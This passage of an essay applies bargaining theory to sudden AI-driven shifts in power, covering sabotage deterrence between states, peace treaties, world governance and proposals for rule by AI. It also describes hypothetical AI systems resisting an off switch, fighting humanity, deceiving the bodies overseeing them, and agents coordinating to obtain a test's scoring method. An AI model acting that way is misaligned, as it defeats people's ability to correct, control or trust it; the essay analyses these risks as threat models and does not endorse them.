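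The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8, it won't accept less than 0.7. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, it won't concede more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the two together would lose by fighting. They can't settle the disagreement simply by sharing what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength.

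Rivals who agree on all the facts may still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are disputing, and both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A will then accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves B at most 0.2. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 by fighting now, so it attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave B a permanent 0.35, and A would promise it. But B knows that nothing will stop A from asking for more once A is stronger.

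| A's later chance of winning | Least that A will then accept | Most that B can then keep | B's return from fighting now | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Fight |

In general, B has a reason to attack when

p₂ − p₁ > c_A + c_B

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side. A shift in power leads to war if it is larger than the combined cost of fighting.

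This calculation counts only the division after the shift. If the years before it matter too, A can keep the peace by giving B a larger share during them. Suppose those years account for a third of everything at stake. B could take half the prize until the shift and 0.2 of it afterwards, for a weighted average of 0.3, which is as much as it would get by fighting. If the shift comes sooner, A can offer less because the larger share lasts for less time.

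### Why AI could shift power suddenly

Rapid progress in AI could produce this kind of shift. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems that design their own successors. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A state that achieved this first might learn to track a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that worked. Nuclear weapons discourage war by making it ruinous. A state that could prevent retaliation would be more likely to win and would lose less by fighting, so both sides of the inequality would move towards war.

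A lead in software takes time to become a lead in weapons, because somebody still has to build and test the missile defence. That delay gives the rivals time to bargain, but it also gives the weaker one time to attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent a shift in power that was still some years away.

### Could humans and AI go to war?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AGI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what we will do, and are about as powerful as we are. Weaker systems would pose little threat, and far stronger ones would have no reason to negotiate with us.

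The AI systems wouldn't need a government of their own. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes at the companies that use them, then pooling resources and protecting one another, or fighting a civil war inside a weak state. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AI systems can coordinate without anyone's permission, though those agents were trying to get a test's scoring method, not independence.

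The usual obstacles to a bargain would all be worse in such a conflict. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Many people might regard AI as a docile tool and so put their own chance of victory at 100%, which would leave them no reason to offer anything.

Power could also shift quickly. Goldstein gives three reasons: models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up AI research. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed the evidence for sudden jumps in 2023, arguing that many of them come from tests that give no credit until an answer is completely right. Even without sudden jumps, a shift in power can cause trouble if it is large and fast compared with the cost of war.

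Some of the obvious compromises would change the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes stronger and can demand more next time. Accepting an off switch would weaken it. Goldstein compares this with disputes over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the territory also gets an advantage in the next fight.

His last concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

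| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In wars between people, shared customs give each side that confidence. Each army has civilians and cities to protect, so each can expect the other to understand why they should be spared. But an AI may have no civilians to protect, its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities, and germ warfare can't hurt it.

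Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on how fast they grow, and trade between people and AI. He would also make the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems the vote or their own territory, such as Antarctica. Under the model, these last remedies are risky because an AI with land, property and legal rights has more to lose from war but also more to fight with. A cap on growth doesn't have this drawback and would also help with conflicts between states, but someone would have to enforce it on all of them. Proposals for keeping the peace differ most over this enforcement.

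| Route to peace | How it would stop B from attacking A | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | B can cheaply disable the project that would make A stronger | B may miss the project, or start a war by attacking it |
| A universal peace treaty | Breaking the treaty makes war more expensive | Nobody can make a powerful state keep it |
| A world system of governance | A common authority holds A to its promises | It will probably come too late |
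| Rule by AI | Both sides accept the decisions of a system that neither controls | People may be unable to remove a faulty system |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote their strategy. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them or escape its makers' control. Because every government can foresee this, the prospect of sabotage should deter them all from attempting such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

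The sabotage can escalate in steps. Spies first read a developer's messages. Hackers or bribed employees then quietly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

In the bargaining model, sabotage gives B a third option. Suppose B can stop A's project at a loss of 0.02, and the two then settle on 0.6 for A. B ends up with 0.38, which is better than fighting (0.3) or waiting (0.2), so A has little reason to start a project that B can always stop.

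Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists, since data centres are large and fragile and burying one would take years. They recommend that governments keep data centres vulnerable, build them far from cities, agree on what each step of escalation means, and let inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from one that runs ordinary chatbots. AI might do some of the inspecting, because it could read secret code and report only whether the project broke the rules.

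The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on visibility. Everyone can see a missile launch, but a government may not know that a rival's next model will be the decisive one, and the rival's own engineers may not know either. Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide, but a government that mistakes it for a software fault won't be deterred by it.

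If a government discovers the sabotage, it may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The worm delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran retaliated with missiles. A similar attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centre would be far more dangerous.

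Deterrence also has to work every year. If the chance of failure is 2% a year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years is about 64%. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a model, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. They accept that the standoff should not go on for decades, and hope that the threat of sabotage will push governments into inspections and agreements. Deterrence may therefore be a decent way to gain time, but somebody still has to use that time to build something more durable.

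### A treaty against war

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper worry that superintelligence could arrive while states still regard war as normal. One state might use it to conquer the others, or the superintelligence might fight on its own behalf. They propose a treaty committing every state to end its present wars and start no new ones, along with a convention on cyberweapons and AI.

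Carayannis and Draper rely on a theory called conforming instrumentalism, which holds that governments follow international rules partly because the rules are useful to them and partly because they care about their standing with other governments. They hope that their proposed peace treaty would restrain the states that develop superintelligence. It might even restrain a superintelligence that valued peace and conformity, but such an AI would already be much less of a threat.

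States have already tried to end war by treaty. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, Germany, Italy and Japan joined most other states in renouncing war as an instrument of policy, but within eleven years all three had invaded other countries. The United Nations Charter has banned aggression since 1945, but Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, invaded Ukraine in 2022. The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the 1928 pact nevertheless slowly made conquest illegitimate, and that states have kept far less conquered territory since the Second World War than before.

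In the bargaining model, an imperfect treaty could prevent a war without stopping A's rise or making either side more trustworthy. Suppose its sanctions and the loss of trade raise the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 for each side. After the shift in power, A will then settle for as little as 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, leaving B with up to 0.3. Fighting now would bring B only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so B keeps the peace.

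This works only if other countries impose the sanctions, and they are least likely to impose them on the state that leads in AI, because they need its products. States can also violate an agreement in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then expanded its programme. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reports that the programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same problem with a pause in AI development, because without verification each side will suspect the other of continuing in secret and so will continue itself.

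### A world system of governance

Jebari and Adler, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, think something stronger will probably emerge, which they call a world system of governance. They use the term for global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a union like the EU on a global scale.

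Such a system could make A's promise credible. If a court with enough power behind it guaranteed B a permanent 0.35, B would have no reason to attack, and A would keep 0.65 without a war. The system could also end dangerous competition in peacetime. The Soviet smallpox programme, for example, endangered people everywhere even though the two superpowers never fought each other directly.

Jebari and Adler base their forecast on three schools of thought in international relations.

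Realists hold that states seek security above all, because no higher authority provides it. After 1945 some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this situation too dangerous to last, since even a small state could now destroy a large one. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist in this tradition, proposes a federal arrangement rather than a world state. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.

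Constructivists place more weight on ideas such as honour. Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and will keep struggling until they have this recognition as a right. In his view, only a world state can enforce such a right, so he considers one inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years.

Liberals look to trade, shared institutions and democracy for lasting peace. Trade makes war more expensive and creates a need for common rules. Institutions are hard to set up but easy to keep, and democracies rarely fight one another.

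Recent trends weaken the case for the liberal version. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but it had already reached about 61% in 2008. V-Dem's figures also show democracy declining. Deudney's argument is mainly about what would make people safe, and states don't always do that. Wendt's argument depends on the struggle for recognition having only one stable outcome, which nobody can check within a lifetime.

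John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, rejects the whole forecast. He thinks international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and can't restrain them, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans well, since satellites, drones and cyberattacks cross them easily. His objection about institutions is more damaging, but they leave it to his liberal critics to answer.

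Even if Wendt's forecast is right, its timing is a problem. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster within Wendt's 200 years would be about 31%. If AI shifts the balance of power within ten years, a world system that takes two centuries to form will come too late for the danger it could best prevent.

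A world state also wouldn't necessarily end war. Goldstein notes that most wars are now fought inside states, and that these wars cause most war deaths. A province that expected to lose influence under a world government would be in the same position as B, and it might rebel before the government grew stronger. Veitas and Weinbaum also object that world government adds another layer of control.

Deudney's version avoids much of this because it puts only the worst weapons under joint control and leaves most of politics alone. A similar body for AI could inspect the largest data centres and limit how fast any country's systems improved. If it kept p₂ − p₁ below the combined cost of war, it would remove B's reason to attack without governing schools or taxes. It would still be a kind of world authority, since the strongest states would have to obey it, but it would have much narrower powers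 than the one Wendt has in mind.

### Core Central

Handing the task to AI might avoid a long wait for states to trust one another. Torres's supersingleton is the extreme case. Meraki, the imagined world from Cambridge, is a gentler version. The Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, a podcast with two of Meraki's creators, explains how this world comes about and calls it "Core Central", after its main AI system.

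In the story, unity begins with trade. The EU becomes more federal, and countries in South America and Africa form similar unions. Governments then bring the Core system into their decisions because it is useful. It serves many countries at once, so it looks for choices that are fair to all of them, and they start to cooperate almost without intending to. Other countries see how well the members are doing and join. The podcast's host describes the result as a single world government, but one of the creators says the story ends just before the countries vote on whether to merge.

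The creators want only one such AI because, even if two both wanted to help humanity, a small difference in their values might lead to a large conflict, with people caught between them. The regional systems, which the creators compare to the arms of an octopus, have so much autonomy because signals take too long to cross the world for a machine that thinks so fast.

The snowball effect is plausible for small countries, which gain a voice in the system. The creators admit that powerful countries would lose status and that dictators would lose nearly everything. Every new member shifts power away from these holdouts. A nuclear-armed dictator who watches the rest of the world join is in B's position and has a reason to act before the last neighbour joins.

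Core Central also pushes people towards unity with measures that are unpopular at first. The main check on it is the UN agency, but as CSER explains, an AI system created that agency, and the avatars on its staff constantly receive instructions from the Core system. Such an agency might notice an honest mistake, but it would be much less useful against deliberate deception by the Core. The creators themselves mention the danger of totalitarianism, and hope that people and AI can keep each other in check.

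### Alexander's proposals for a handover

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the general idea, under the name "handoverism", in an October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. Handoverism holds that people should put their own interests first, but that AI with the right values might serve those interests best if it were in charge. Alexander distinguishes this from successionism, the belief that AI should replace people even against their interests. He sees the state as a service provider. He expects people to let robots collect the rubbish if they do it better, and he sees no reason in principle to treat legislators differently.

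He arranges five proposals from weakest to strongest, and the first three already raise the main difficulties.

The weakest, "Kemalist AI", is meant to prevent the kind of coup Forethought describes, in which whoever commands the robots no longer needs willing soldiers. Requiring the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs to approve every order doesn't help much, because those few people could agree to share power among themselves. Alexander would therefore build military AI that is loyal to democracy rather than to any person or office. This goes further than Forethought's proposal that military AI should refuse illegal orders, because it would make the AI ultimately responsible for protecting the constitution.

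The name refers to the Turkish army, which long regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. The precedent is a bad one, because the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997, each time claiming to protect the republic. AI soldiers would likewise have to judge what counts as an attack on democracy, and they might be wrong.

In the next proposal, "President Claude", Alexander imagines a constitutional amendment that lets a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's model run against four well-known American politicians. It can't lie, wants only to serve the public, and knows when to defer to people's wishes. He asks readers to accept these premises and say whether they would vote for it. Many people might well do so, but real voters would have to take its perfection on trust, because an AI that was only pretending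 to be honest would presumably give the same speeches as an honest one. With a human politician, they can draw comparisons with thousands of others they have known.

In the "Parliament of Angels", every voter has an AI delegate. You might train yours with essays, a questionnaire or the name of a political commentator you mostly agree with. It then spends thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates and votes as you would if you were better informed. You can overrule it at any time. Alexander ranks this as stronger than the AI presidency, but it leaves voters more power if they use their right to overrule their delegates. It would need delegates that represent people accurately. In Shao's experiments, however, AI stand-ins agreed with one another far more often than the people they replaced did.

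### Legitimacy, error and irreversibility

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects government by AI for the same reason he rejects autocracy. In November 2026 Axios reported that rival executives were attacking the view that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, which Axios called common inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply in full in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei argues that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

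This objection is strong against Core Central, which gains influence before anyone votes on a merger, but weaker against President Claude, which would win an election and could lose the next one. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies the complaint about legitimacy much earlier, arguing that nobody voted on whether companies should build such powerful AI at all and that Amodei has made that choice for everyone. Amodei told CBS in September that he would favour some kind of joint governance of AI by elected governments. That would make the companies more accountable, but China would not belong to such a group and would see a club of democracies with the most powerful AI as a rising A.

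An error is more dangerous when people cannot correct it. A bad human president leaves office after four or eight years, but an AI president that also commanded an AI army would leave only if both systems complied with the election result, and the same fault might stop both from complying.

Irreversibility can also count in favour of a handover. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, while a handover to AI has a single 20% chance of going wrong and is safe for ever if it doesn't. After about 23 years, the cumulative risk of deterrence exceeds 20%. Any constant yearly risk eventually accumulates to more than any one-off risk short of certainty, and this is probably the best argument for some kind of final authority.

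But the handover could happen later. Suppose that ten more years of research would cut its risk from 20% to 5%. Waiting adds about a 10% risk that deterrence fails in the meantime, so the total is about 14%, and waiting is safer. These figures are invented, and others could reverse the answer. If deterrence failed in 3% of years, the total risk of waiting would be about 30%, compared with 20% for a handover now.

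Mowshowitz dislikes a handover but knows of no better plan except not building superintelligence. The other alternatives he has seen seem to him either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to impose one.

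A handover might also happen without anyone choosing it, as in gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's views rather than the company's, describes how competition could push firms into it. An unchosen handover would bring none of the benefits claimed for rule by AI, because each firm or ministry would have its own system. Rivalries and shifts in power would continue, and fewer people would be in a position to stop a war.

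### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments began to act on some of these problems in the autumn of 2026. The United States announced its incident channel and "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi. In its statement, China called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. On 29 September, Trump and the six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers a committee of each company's board and outside auditors. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

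The incident channel is meant to clear up misunderstandings. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, had a similar purpose. A channel like this can't make a promise credible, and neither government has agreed to let the other limit its AI. Trump said in the same week that the United States would not put on the brakes.

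The accord covers companies, not states, and for now its auditors can't give China any information that would reassure it. They could still matter later, because an international agreement would need people who know how to inspect an AI laboratory.

AI's abilities advanced faster than diplomacy. *The Silent Consensus* describes a series of disclosures, which some people called "Black October", of serious flaws that leading AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Companies could repair the flaws they heard about, but any government that found one first and kept it secret could have used it as a weapon.

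In early November, Anthropic said it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Amodei later said that limits on such self-improvement may be necessary. These limits would be close to the cap Goldstein recommends, but a limit that one company sets for itself may only help its rivals catch up.

These events fit deterrence and diplomacy between independent states much better than they fit a world authority or rule by AI, but they don't yet show that deterrence and diplomacy are working. It would be a useful sign if either government reported a serious AI accident that the other hadn't noticed, because it would be giving up an advantage in order to be believed.
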